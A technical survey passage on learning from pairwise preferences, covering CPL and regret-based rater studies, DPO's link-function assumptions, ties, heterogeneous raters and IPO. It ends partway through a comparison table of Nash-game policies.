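With a reference policy, each log-probability becomes a log-ratio. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) uses this version for robot control, along with labels marking each clip as safe or unsafe. At γ = 1, this version has the same formula as the masked multi-turn loss from Xiong and colleagues, who call that loss biased when a person writes the messages between actions. Both papers are right because they make different assumptions about raters, so we can't tell from the formula alone whether the loss suits a random environment.

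Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL learns the optimal policy if it has unlimited regret-based votes on all pairs of clips and the network can represent that policy. Once the predicted vote probabilities are right for every pair, the summed advantages are right up to a constant shared by all clips. As in DPO, this constant is fixed because the policy's action probabilities must add up to 1. Summing over the possible last actions then removes the last step from the equation, and repeating this for earlier steps shows that the advantage of every action is right.

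The theorem requires raters to judge actions by their advantages under the objective with its penalty or bonus, while a person would more naturally compare an action with the best one available. For a single decision in one state, both measures give the difference in Q, but they can disagree across states. Suppose raters compare the gamble with an action worth 0 in another state, where the only alternative is worth −10. Each is the best choice in its state, so raters who use ordinary regret would split their votes evenly. But with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the advantages are 0.256 and 0.693, and under the loss's formula the gamble should win only 39% of the votes. The error shrinks as β does, because for one decision between two actions the two measures differ by at most β · log 2. Hejna and colleagues suggest that people might judge relative to a reference policy if they have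 seen only a fixed set of behaviours, and add that they don't believe anyone had considered this premise before.

CPL also shares DPO's problem with actions that nobody compared. To address this, Hejna and colleagues multiply the loser's sum by a number λ between 0 and 1, usually 0.5. Raising the log-probabilities of both clips equally then lowers the loss, which keeps the policy near recorded behaviour. Multiplying by λ also makes the loss inexact, but the error is small for the gamble at β = 1, where λ = 0.5 moves the probability of gambling from 0.646 to about 0.655.

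### CPL on simulated robots

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks from MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer. For each task, they recorded 2,500 attempts by policies that succeeded roughly half the time, then cut 64-step clips from the recordings. To label pairs of clips, they trained a separate "oracle" policy until it always succeeded, then used its value estimates to calculate which clip had less regret.

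CPL's main competitor, P-IQL, fits a reward model to the comparisons and then applies reinforcement learning to the stored data. With 10,000 comparisons and direct readings of the robot's state, CPL did better than the earlier methods on five of the six tasks. With camera images, CPL and P-IQL performed about equally on most tasks when comparisons were sparse, but when every clip was compared with every other, CPL did better on four tasks and tied on one. PPO didn't consistently beat CPL, even with 3.84 million extra steps in the simulator.

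On images, CPL also trained faster than P-IQL, taking 10.2 hours instead of 16.5, and used 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million.

These results don't show that people judge by regret, because the researchers generated the labels from regret. The labels didn't obviously disadvantage P-IQL. Its reward model learns approximately the optimal advantage, which P-IQL then uses as a reward, and Hejna and colleagues prove that using the optimal advantage this way leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

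The MetaWorld tests don't cover random transitions. Hejna and colleagues also made each task's goal visible to the policy to remove randomness from the reward. They calculated the labels as the reward collected plus the change in value, which equals negative regret only when transitions are deterministic. With random transitions, the same formula would give labels based on the change in expected return, which would again include the luck term.

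They also trained CPL on human votes about simulated walking and hopping robots, with 100 votes for each "expert" dataset and 500 for each "replay" dataset. Because they had so few votes, they first fitted a model that predicts votes on whole clips and used it to label many more pairs. Preference Transformer, the third method in the table, fits a more elaborate reward model before reinforcement learning. Higher scores are better.

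| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

Hejna and colleagues suggest that the poor result on Walker replay may have occurred because the votes didn't follow regret, since one person cast them all by a rule planned in advance. They didn't test this explanation. If it is correct, the result shows how much worse CPL can perform when raters judge by something other than regret. These simulators are also deterministic, so the experiments don't test CPL's main theoretical advantage over DPO.

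### How people voted in a delivery game

The 2022 paper includes a study of real votes. The researchers recruited 143 people online and taught them a game in which a van crosses a 10 by 10 grid. Each move costs $1, or $2 on brick. The van can pick up coins worth $1 and hit roadblocks that cost $1. It earns $50 at its destination and loses $50 if it hits a sheep. Participants played the game, then voted on pairs of short clips, mostly three moves long. The researchers removed 58 people who failed a comprehension test and 35 who ever preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. This left 50 people and 1,812 votes.

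They then measured how well each account predicted the votes under the true rewards, using the same log loss that reward models use. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69, while summed rewards gave 0.62 and regret gave 0.57. Regret predicted the votes better, but neither account predicted them well, since these losses correspond to giving the actual vote a typical probability of 54% for summed rewards and 57% for regret. The gap between the accounts may be larger than in ordinary data, because the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the accounts disagree.

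A more direct check used pairs of clips with the same difference in reward. People still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more, with a correlation of about 0.3.

The researchers also fitted rewards to the votes under each account and calculated the best policy for each fitted reward. Both accounts led to near-optimal policies with about 180 votes or more, but regret succeeded more often with fewer. Summed rewards did this well only after the researchers collected more votes, on pairs chosen to fix a problem with the first 1,437. On those votes alone, summed rewards led to policies worse than random moves.

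The error came from comparing clips of equal length. Adding $2 to the reward for every move changes both totals by the same amount, so the votes stay the same. But this changes the optimal policy, because a van that earns $1 per move does best by never finishing its delivery. The extra pairs included clips that ended early, which made it possible to infer the reward for a move. Fitting rewards to fixed-length clips is likely to cause the same problem in any task that can end early.

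The van always went where the player sent it, so regret and change in expected return are the same number in this study. The votes are good evidence that people consider where a clip leaves the van as well as the reward in the clip, but they can't show whether people would still credit a good decision that turned out badly, as DPO requires when transitions are random.

### Training raters to follow one account

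Developers could teach people to vote in the way the loss assumes, instead of finding out how they already vote. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this on the delivery game. Control groups learned the game but got no help with voting. Other groups saw each clip's total reward or regret on the screen, learned to calculate it, or answered a differently worded question. For each measure, reward or regret, the table gives the share of votes that went to the clip it favoured, first for the control group and then for the group steered towards that measure.

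| Method | People per group | Agreement with summed rewards | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number on screen | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teach it, then collect votes in a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Change only the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Without any steering, votes agreed with regret more often than with summed rewards in all four experiments. Showing the number had the largest effect on regret votes, but it requires the true reward, which a real project doesn't have. Teaching is more practical and worked for both accounts in the same game, but only the habit of adding up rewards carried over to a new spaceship game. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" also moved people towards summed rewards, while asking "Which path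 reflects better decision-making?" made little difference.

The regret lessons taught participants to compare the "biggest possible final score", which is the reward so far plus the most the van could still earn. This score ranks clips from the same start by regret in a deterministic game, but in a random game a lucky event raises it, so people who followed the lesson would prefer luckier clips.

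One experiment did include random transitions, using tunnels that sent the van to another tunnel at random. Entering a tunnel was a good decision when the van was far from its destination and a bad one when it was close. Ten people per group voted on up to 50 pairs each. In the control group, 67.8% of votes agreed with change in expected return and 65.9% with regret. A gap of 1.9 points in at most 500 votes is too small to show whether people let luck affect their judgments.

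Asking raters about decision-making lowered their agreement with regret to 61.2%, although the drop could be due to chance. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to favour change in expected return, but the votes of raters who were asked it fit regret significantly better than the control group's did. A developer who wants raters to ignore luck therefore has to test how a question affects their votes, even if its wording sounds sensible.

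### What raters can know about the best action

To judge by regret, people must recognise good decisions. The delivery game was designed to make this hard, with bad moves that were easy to spot but a best route that usually wasn't. In the two-game experiment, people who learned the regret rule agreed with it more than people who learned to add up rewards agreed with theirs (6.6 against 4.8 on a seven-point scale). But they rated their ability to apply it lower (4.6 against 6.0) and found it harder to stay focused.

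With random transitions, raters who judge decisions also need to know the odds. Suppose they believe that the gamble pays off 10% of the time instead of 20%. They value it at 0.8, it wins 45% of their votes, and the policy learns to avoid it. More votes from the same people won't correct the mistake. Any belief below 12.5% reverses the order of the two actions. Raters who judge outcomes don't need to know the odds, because they only have to say how good each result was. The odds are then reflected in how often each result occurs, but the training method has to average the results correctly, which DPO doesn't do.

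This makes regret votes most plausible where expert raters know the odds. An experienced support agent may know how customers usually react to an early refund offer, but a rater who has never done the job will probably rely on how the one customer in the transcript reacted. Hiding that reaction would prevent a lucky or unlucky result from affecting the vote, but the rater would then have to guess how customers usually react.

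When a program supplies the labels, they often clearly depend on what happened rather than on how good the decisions were. This is true of labels from a check on the final answer, a test suite or a model that scores the whole conversation. The regret account can't justify using DPO on such labels in a random environment.

The two-stage method depends less on whether raters judged outcomes or decisions, provided that its reward model takes the transitions as input. If votes are based on outcomes, averaging over the payoffs gives the gamble its lead of 0.6, as before. If they are based on regret, the model learns that both payoffs are 0.6 better than the safe action. Reinforcement learning finds the same policy either way. But this doesn't hold for a mixture: if 15% of votes are based on regret and the rest on outcomes, the gamble's average lead is about zero.

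A small pilot can show whether a particular group of raters judges decisions or outcomes. The raters compare pairs of runs in which the policy took the same actions from the same state and only the luck differed, such as a gamble that won and one that lost. Raters who judge decisions will split about evenly, and raters who judge outcomes will nearly always choose the lucky run. In the gamble, DPO ranks the two actions correctly once about 37% of votes are based on regret, but it infers the full difference of 0.6 only if all of them are.

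## Choosing the link between reward differences and votes

Besides knowing what raters judge, we need to know how strongly a difference in reward affects their votes. DPO assumes the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model. This assumption enters late in the derivation, so developers can replace it and keep the rest of the derivation.

### The general loss

As Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, point out, the reward-policy formula doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry model. Whatever curve the raters follow, the optimal policy gives the reward difference between two responses as

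d = β · log( π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ) − β · log( π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ).

The constant β · log Z(x) cancels in d, the first response's reward minus the second's, so we can use any increasing link function F to give the probability F(d) that the first response wins. The loss is −log F(d) when the first response wins and −log(1 − F(d)) when the second wins. If F is symmetric, so that F(−d) = 1 − F(d), we can always put the winner first and use −log F(d). Choosing the logistic function for F gives DPO.

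Z(x) cancels only if the vote depends on the rewards solely through their difference. If raters stop reading carefully when both responses are bad, the vote also depends on how low the rewards are, and Z(x) doesn't cancel.

### Normal noise instead of Gumbel noise

If the noise in raters' perceptions is normal instead of Gumbel, we get the *probit model*. If we scale the noise so that the difference between its values for two responses has a standard deviation of 1, F is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, Φ. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and raters follow this model.

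| Comparison | True difference | Share of votes | Difference inferred with the logistic link |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 1 | 0.841 | 1.67 |
| C against B | 1 | 0.841 | 1.67 |
| C against A | 2 | 0.977 | 3.76 |

The first two rows together imply that C's reward exceeds A's by 3.34, but the third implies a difference of 3.76, so no single set of rewards fits. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the DPO loss is lowest when the rewards for A, B and C are 0, 1.73 and 3.46. With the reference probabilities used earlier (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) and β = 1, the resulting policy chooses C with probability 0.743 instead of the optimal 0.529. Its objective value is 0.917, compared with 1.027 for the optimal policy and 0.700 for the reference.

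Most of this loss occurs because the fitted rewards are 1.73 times too large, which has the same effect as lowering β to 0.58. A developer who chooses β by testing the finished models would correct much of the error without knowing its cause.

The rest comes from the shape of the curve. A true difference of 4 would appear as 10.4 under the logistic link, which exaggerates large differences more than small ones. The inferred differences therefore depend on which pairs raters see. C's inferred lead over A is 3.34 if raters compare only A with B and B with C, and 3.76 if they compare only A with B and A with C. More votes or a larger network would not remove this dependence.

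Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) give the general condition in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. A reward with the logistic link can explain the votes exactly only if their log-odds add up to zero around every triangle of responses, such as C over B, B over A, then A over C. Here the sum is 1.67 + 1.67 − 3.76 = −0.42, even though raters rank the three responses consistently. Wills and colleagues average the squared sum over triangles and prove that, under some bounds on the preferences, the unavoidable extra loss is at least a constant times this average.

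Replacing σ with Φ in the loss recovers the differences of 1 and 2 but makes training more sensitive to careless votes. If a vote goes against a response whose implied reward under the policy is 4 higher, the weight on the update is 0.98 with the logistic link and 4.2 with the probit link. The probit weight keeps growing with the size of the disagreement, while the logistic weight never exceeds 1. Where raters sometimes click at random, a link with a floor and a ceiling is safer, such as 0.05 + 0.9 · σ(d), which matches the 10% error rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed.

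### Rankings and ties

The version of DPO's loss for rankings comes from the Plackett-Luce model, in which the rater picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking a response is proportional to exp(reward). If responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the ranking C, B, A has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486.

Developers often break rankings into pairs. Under Plackett-Luce, each pair taken alone follows Bradley-Terry, so with unlimited data, fitting the pairs gives the same rewards as fitting the full rankings. But the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses come from a single judgment, so counting them as 36 independent votes makes the error estimate too small.

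Raters may also find two responses equally good. Chen and colleagues adapt two older models of ties, both of which depend only on d. In the Rao-Kupper model, a rater declares a tie unless the perceived difference passes a threshold α, so the first response wins with probability σ(d − α) and the second with probability σ(−d − α). In the Davidson model, the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. Chen and colleagues choose both models' parameters so that equally good responses tie half the time.

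The table shows what happens when the true reward difference is 2 and a developer uses ordinary DPO, either discarding ties or making raters choose at random when they see no difference.

| Model of ties | First wins | Tie | Second wins | DPO infers, ties discarded | DPO infers, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | 71.1% | 24.6% | 4.3% | 2.80 | 1.61 |
| Davidson | 53.4% | 39.3% | 7.2% | 2.00 | 1.00 |

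Under the Davidson model, discarding ties wastes data but doesn't distort the estimated reward difference, because the odds of a win against a loss still follow the Bradley-Terry model. Under the Rao-Kupper model, discarding ties exaggerates that difference.

Chen and colleagues tested the two losses on translation and summarisation. For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 versions of each sentence. The best and worst versions by an automatic quality score formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs made the results worse with ordinary DPO, but not with either tie model. The tied pairs also kept the policy closer to the reference. No rater declared any of these ties, so the experiment shows how to use close pairs but not which model describes how people judge. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes another extension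 of Bradley-Terry for ties.

### Learning without knowing the link

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, asks what we can learn if the link function F is completely unknown. Doubling every reward and stretching F to match leaves all the votes unchanged, so we can't determine the scale of the rewards from votes. Kallus therefore fixes the allowed KL divergence instead of β. After training, the developer rescales the log-ratios until the policy reaches that divergence on a sample of prompts.

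Votes can determine the rewards up to scale and the usual constant for each prompt, because reward differences between responses must add up. In the probit example, the logistic link gives differences of 1.67, 1.67 and 3.76, which don't add up, while the probit link gives 1, 1 and 2, which do. Kallus proves that with at least three responses and enough variety in the differences, only a change of scale preserves all such sums.

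The result requires a policy class that contains the optimal policy, and comparisons that cover the responses the reference policy produces. It also requires the same link for every pair, which fails if raters are more careless with long responses than with short ones.

Kallus proposes three ways to train:

- PSPO alternates between improving the policy and fitting the best increasing curve to the votes. Kallus proves that it finds the right policy with enough data, but not how fast.
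- OSPO estimates the curve by smoothing the votes of pairs with similar values of d. Small errors in the curve have little effect on the policy, and the proof gives a rate of improvement.
- RSPO avoids estimating the curve. It compares one pair of responses with another and tries to give larger differences to pairs that the first response won. Its practical version replaces DPO's loss on each vote with log(1 + exp(−s_i − s_j)), where s_i and s_j are the winners' leads in log-ratio in two separate votes.

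In a simulation with ten actions and 1,000 votes, Kallus generated votes from an average of two logistic curves, one shifted left and the other right. All the methods did well with no shift. As the shift grew, DPO and RSPO got worse, PSPO changed little, and OSPO did best throughout. A small test with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had similar results, except that PSPO and OSPO were less stable and RSPO was the steadiest of the three. Simulating votes with a reward model allowed control over the link, but it doesn't show how far real raters depart from the logistic curve.

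Zhang and Ying's ZPG algorithm needs a known link to convert vote shares into reward differences. Their later method, *Sign-SZPO*, removes this requirement by using only the direction of the majority vote. Like ZPG, it compares the current policy with a slightly perturbed one. It collects N votes between batches of D trajectories from the two policies, then moves towards the perturbed policy if that policy wins most of the votes, and in the opposite direction otherwise.

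The link must be increasing, smooth and symmetric, with a positive slope at zero. Transitions can be random, but the batches must be large enough for the better policy to win a majority. With a batch size of D = 1, the gamble from earlier sections would still lose to the safe action. The smallest difference in expected reward that the votes can reliably reveal shrinks roughly as H/√D, where H is the number of steps. Like ZPG, the method is guaranteed only to reach a stationary point. It also can't weigh a gain in reward against a KL penalty, because a sign contains no information about size.

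Zhang and Ying tested the method on two simulated robots, with one pair of trajectories per update. One set of votes followed the logistic link, and the other followed a linear link cut off at 0 and 1. The other methods in the table assumed the logistic link for both sets.

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
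| Reward model + PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

Sign-SZPO lost little when the link changed, while ZPG lost 388 points on one robot and 248 on the other. Online DPO lost 232 points on HalfCheetah but hardly any on Hopper. In every column, the choice of method mattered much more than the choice of link, so the link is probably not the first thing for a developer to check after a poor result on a similar task.

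### Raters who want different things

Raters who share one reward may still differ in how sharply they respond to it. Averaging their curves still gives a function of d, so the general loss applies with a different F. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes MixDPO, which averages over a learned distribution of these sensitivities.

Differences in taste are harder to handle. Suppose 40% of raters put the first response 4 points above the second, and 60% put it 2 points below. The average difference is 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = +0.4. If each rater follows Bradley-Terry, the first response wins

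0.4 × 0.982 + 0.6 × 0.119 = 0.464

of the votes, and DPO infers a difference of −0.14. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the policy chooses the first response with probability 0.464, while maximising average reward would require 0.599. The mistake is the same as with the gamble, except that the chance now lies in who votes. A reward model fitted to the same votes makes it too, and here there is no outcome to add to its input.

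The error can be large. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of people prefer one response by 1 point and the other 30% prefer the alternative by M points. The first response wins at least 51.2% of the votes however large M is. For one common kind of data, Aouad and colleagues show that the fitted reward is a weighted average of people's rewards, with each person's weight proportional to how unpredictable their votes are, so people with strong preferences count for less because they vote more predictably.

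Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) argue in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that weighted averages are the only reasonable way to combine different people's rewards. Each person's votes determine their rewards only up to a constant. Adding a constant to one person's rewards can change who is worst off, but not how responses rank by average reward. This assumes that we can compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's. Someone who rejects that assumption might prefer to follow the majority.

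DPO doesn't reliably follow the majority either. Shirali and colleagues show that it ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the share of votes each wins against alternatives drawn from the dataset, so the ranking depends on the mix of alternatives in the dataset. In their example, two equal groups give responses A, B and C rewards of (6, 1, 4) and (3, 9, 4). B has the highest average reward. DPO ranks B first if C makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but ranks A first if C makes up 4%.

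To see how often this might matter, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 Pew survey questions. Changing the mix of alternatives could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. The data were answers to multiple-choice questions rather than votes on text, so the figures are only suggestive for language models.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far average utility can fall below the best possible in the worst case. Each person has utilities between 0 and 1, and b is how sharply votes respond to them. With one vote per person, no method can guarantee more than about 2/b of the best possible average utility when b is large. At b = 5, the limit is 39%. For DPO and the two-stage method, the ratio of the best average utility to the one achieved can grow exponentially with b when a KL limit applies.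 The ratio has no upper bound if developers choose the two responses in a pair together instead of independently.

### What votes can reveal about groups

The 46.4% in the example could also come from identical raters whose reward for the first response is 0.14 lower than for the second. The average difference is positive in the example and negative with identical raters, but the anonymous votes look the same. Shirali and colleagues prove that such votes can't determine the ranking by average reward under any continuous link.

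An even split between two responses might mean that every rater is unsure, that half firmly prefer each response, or that everyone would have answered "neither" if allowed. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out what extra data would distinguish these explanations. Asking the same person twice identifies lasting disagreement between people, and letting raters abstain identifies the "neither" answers. Both are needed to identify how much each of the three contributes to the split.

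Asking each rater the same question twice would reveal the groups in the 40/60 example. Two different raters disagree 49.7% of the time, but one rater asked twice gives two different answers only 14.0% of the time. If all the raters were identical, both figures would be 49.7%. This calculation assumes that raters answer afresh the second time. Those who remember their first answer will seem more decided than they are.

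We can't work out the average reward just from knowing that groups exist. If each rater voted many times on the same pair, we could convert each person's vote share into a reward difference and then average the differences, as ZPG does for trajectories. Few raters would tolerate this, so researchers have looked for methods that need fewer votes from each rater.

Shirali and colleagues use two votes per rater to estimate how much rewards vary between people, then correct DPO's predicted vote share for that variation. At the true average reward difference in the 40/60 example, ordinary DPO predicts a share of 59.9%, the corrected version predicts 52.5%, and the actual share is 46.4%. The correction closes just over half of the gap because it is accurate only when rewards vary little between people.

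Shirali and colleagues also give an exact loss for data in which a member of every group votes on every pair, and it uses only the unanimous votes. Suppose there are five equal groups, two with a reward difference of +4 and three with −2. When all five agree, they choose the first response 88.1% of the time. This is σ(2), where 2 is five times the average difference of 0.4. But they agree on only about one pair in 540. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any loss that finds the right policy directly in this way must ignore the pairs on which groups disagree. When they trained Llama-3-8B on simulated groups with different tastes in length, this loss raised agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. The simulation drew new votes for each pair until all groups agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

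Their more practical suggestion is to fit a separate reward model for each group, average the results, relabel the data and then run DPO. This requires knowing who belongs to which group. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) consider groups that nobody has labeled. They argue that binary comparisons aren't enough to learn each group's preferences and that raters need to judge three responses at a time.

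Aouad and colleagues instead assume that people's rewards vary symmetrically around the average. The majority then always prefers the response with the higher average reward, so their *sign estimator* fits a reward that agrees with as many votes as possible, regardless of how much higher the preferred response scores. In simulations with artificial personas based on real people, this cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. The method would fail in the 40/60 example, where a smaller group with strong preferences faces a larger one with weaker preferences. The symmetry assumption may often fail in the same way on controversial topics.

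### Testing the link on held-out votes

A developer can check the curve with votes held out from training. They first calculate d for each held-out pair from the trained policy. They then use half of these votes to fit a logistic curve with an adjustable scale and an *isotonic* curve, which can take any shape that never goes down. Finally, they compare how well the two curves predict the other half. Kallus uses isotonic curves inside PSPO, but they work equally well as a test.

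The adjustable scale matters because an overfitted policy gives differences that are too large, which could be mistaken for a wrong link. Random errors in d can also flatten the observed curve, even when raters follow the logistic curve exactly. The clearest warning of a wrong link is a win rate that levels off below 100%. If 10% of votes are random, a response with a true lead of 4 wins 93.4% of the time instead of 98.2%, and larger leads hardly raise that figure.

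A subtler error in the link's shape is hard to detect this way. In the probit example, the best logistic fit raises the average loss by only about 0.0005 per vote. A more direct test, which doesn't need a trained policy, is to collect many votes on each pair of the same three responses and check whether the log-odds around the triangle add up to zero. We would need about 2,500 votes on each pair to have an 80% chance of detecting the sum of −0.42 at the 5% significance level. Detecting mixed groups of raters can take far fewer votes. In the 40/60 example, asking about 20 raters to repeat a vote would usually show that they disagree with themselves far less than with each other.

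Raters may also favour whichever response they see first, as in the Weibull votes that Zhang and Ying simulated for ZPG. Showing each pair in both orders reveals this bias, and randomising the order makes the link symmetric when averaged over the two orders.

Votes can pass the triangle test without reflecting anyone's preferences. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that if one process generates the winners and another independently generates the losers, the data fit Bradley-Terry exactly. The reward is then the log of the ratio of a response's probability under the first process to its probability under the second. Developers create such data when they take every winner from a large model and every loser from a small one. The logistic link is correct for these data, but the reward measures how much a response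 resembles the large model's writing. Raters would have to check separately whether that resemblance makes the response better.

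## Training on preferences that no reward explains

Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by 90% to 10%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 90% share means that the winner's reward is 2.2 higher. Adding the three differences around the cycle would make A's reward 6.6 higher than itself, which is impossible. No reward fits these votes, whatever increasing link function we use.

If raters compare the three pairs equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward, so DPO returns the reference policy for every β. The average loss stays at its starting value of 0.693, although a model that predicted each pair separately could reach 0.325. The two-stage method, which fits a reward model first, gives the same result. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves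 that DPO and the two-stage method share an optimal policy whether or not votes follow Bradley-Terry, as long as a best-fitting reward exists.

If raters now compare A with each of the others twice as often as they compare B with C, the best-fitting rewards put C 0.41 above A and B 0.41 below A. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the DPO policy then chooses C with probability 0.984. C gains because it beats A, which now appears in four fifths of the comparisons.

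In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) prove the general rule that the Bradley-Terry fit matches each response's average win rate against the policy that produced the responses. Here, those win rates are 0.6 for C, 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B. They also prove that if no reward fits the votes exactly, the fitted reward depends on how often each response is sampled, so the mix of comparisons matters even when the policy class is unrestricted.

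### Why unanimous votes remove the effect of β

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues place DPO in a family of objectives that use preference probabilities directly. For one prompt, the general objective is

maximise over π:  E[ Ψ( P(y beats y′) ) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from π, y′ comes from a fixed *comparison policy* μ, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. The comparison policy is usually the one that wrote the responses in the dataset.

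If Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)) and votes follow Bradley-Terry, Ψ turns each probability back into a reward difference, r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, so the objective with this Ψ is the same as that of DPO and RLHF. If votes don't follow Bradley-Terry, this objective and DPO's loss can give different results. In the unequally sampled cycle, the objective puts C 0.55 above A, compared with 0.41 for DPO's loss.

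This choice of Ψ has no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to Ψ, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. If every rater prefers y to y′, the implied reward difference is infinite. DPO's loss for the pair, −log σ(β × log-ratio difference), then keeps falling as the log-ratio difference grows, so it has no minimum. A larger β changes how fast the loss falls, but with enough training the probability of y′ still gets close to zero.

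Unanimous votes are common because most datasets contain only one vote per pair. Even when three people vote on a pair where 80% of people prefer the first response, all three agree 52% of the time. Developers limit the damage by stopping training early. According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, the two-stage method has some extra protection because reward models are usually regularised and so give finite rewards. If the reward model gives two responses rewards that differ by 5, and β is 5, the target log-ratio difference in stage two is only 1.

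### Identity preference optimization

To keep the penalty effective, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues set Ψ(q) = q. The objective is then the policy's win rate against μ minus the KL penalty. They call the method *identity preference optimization* (IPO).

Write p(y) for the win rate of response y against μ, and g(y) for its log-ratio, log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). The reward-policy formula applies with p(y) as the reward, so the optimal policy satisfies

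g(y) − g(y′) = ( p(y) − p(y′) ) / β.

The normalising constant has cancelled, as in DPO. We could train the policy by minimising the squared difference between the two sides, but p(y) is unknown, and estimating it would take many comparisons per response.

IPO replaces p(y) − p(y′) with a single vote I, which is 1 if y wins and 0 if it loses. The two can differ for an individual pair, but the replacement changes the expected loss only by a constant. When we expand the square, the vote affects the policy only through the product of I and g(y) − g(y′). If y and y′ are independent draws from μ, this product averages to the mean of g(y) · (2p(y) − 1). Using p(y) − p(y′) in place of I gives the same average, because p(y) averages one half over μ.

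Each vote enters once in each order, with a target of 1/β when the winner comes first and 0 when the loser does. Combining the two squares gives the IPO loss:

( g(y_w) − g(y_l) − 1/(2β) )²

This loss has a minimum even when every comparison of a pair favors the same response. The table shows the probability that the trained policy assigns to the first of two responses when the reference policy is uniform.

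| Votes for the first response | β | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.900 | 0.599 |
| 90% | 5 | 0.608 | 0.520 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.000 | 0.622 |
| 100% | 5 | 1.000 | 0.525 |

The same β has different effects in DPO and IPO, because DPO's rewards can be any size while IPO's win rates lie between 0 and 1. A developer who switches from DPO to IPO therefore has to choose β again.

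In a simulation with three responses and one vote on each pair, all consistent with a single order, DPO put all its probability on the top response at every β tested, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. Another simulation, in which one of four responses beat each of the others 75% of the time, is less convincing. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that at β = 0.1, IPO favoured this response while DPO favoured one that beat a single rival 99% of the time. But if all pairs are equally common, the Bradley-Terry fit scores the consistent winner 0.86 higher than that response, so DPO's optimum also favours the consistent winner. Either some pairs were compared more often than others or training hadn't reached the optimum.

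IPO's target still depends on μ, even when votes follow Bradley-Terry. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. C's win rate exceeds B's by 0.20 if μ is uniform, by 0.17 if μ gives A a probability of 80%, and by 0.22 if it gives C a probability of 80%. DPO would infer a reward difference of 1 between B and C in all three cases, an advantage that IPO gives up when the Bradley-Terry model is right.

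With other votes, the comparison policy μ can change the ranking. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that no fixed μ ensures that IPO ranks a response first whenever it beats every other response. For example, if A beats B and C 51% of the time and B beats C 99% of the time, a uniform μ puts B first. μ does not change the ranking if the responses can be ordered so that preferences never weaken as responses get further apart. All Bradley-Terry votes meet this condition.

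### A game between two policies

*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) points out that a policy that does well against μ may lose to some other policy. To avoid this, we can look for a policy that no other policy beats. We can treat this as a game in which two players each choose a policy to win as many votes as possible. At a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing policy alone. Because the players have the same options, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the votes against any opponent.

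In the 90% cycle, the equilibrium is to choose A, B and C equally often. The equilibrium is less obvious when the vote shares differ, such as when A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 70%. The table compares policies for this case, with a uniform reference policy, equal sampling and β = 0.1.

| Policy | A | B | C | Best win rate an opponent can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
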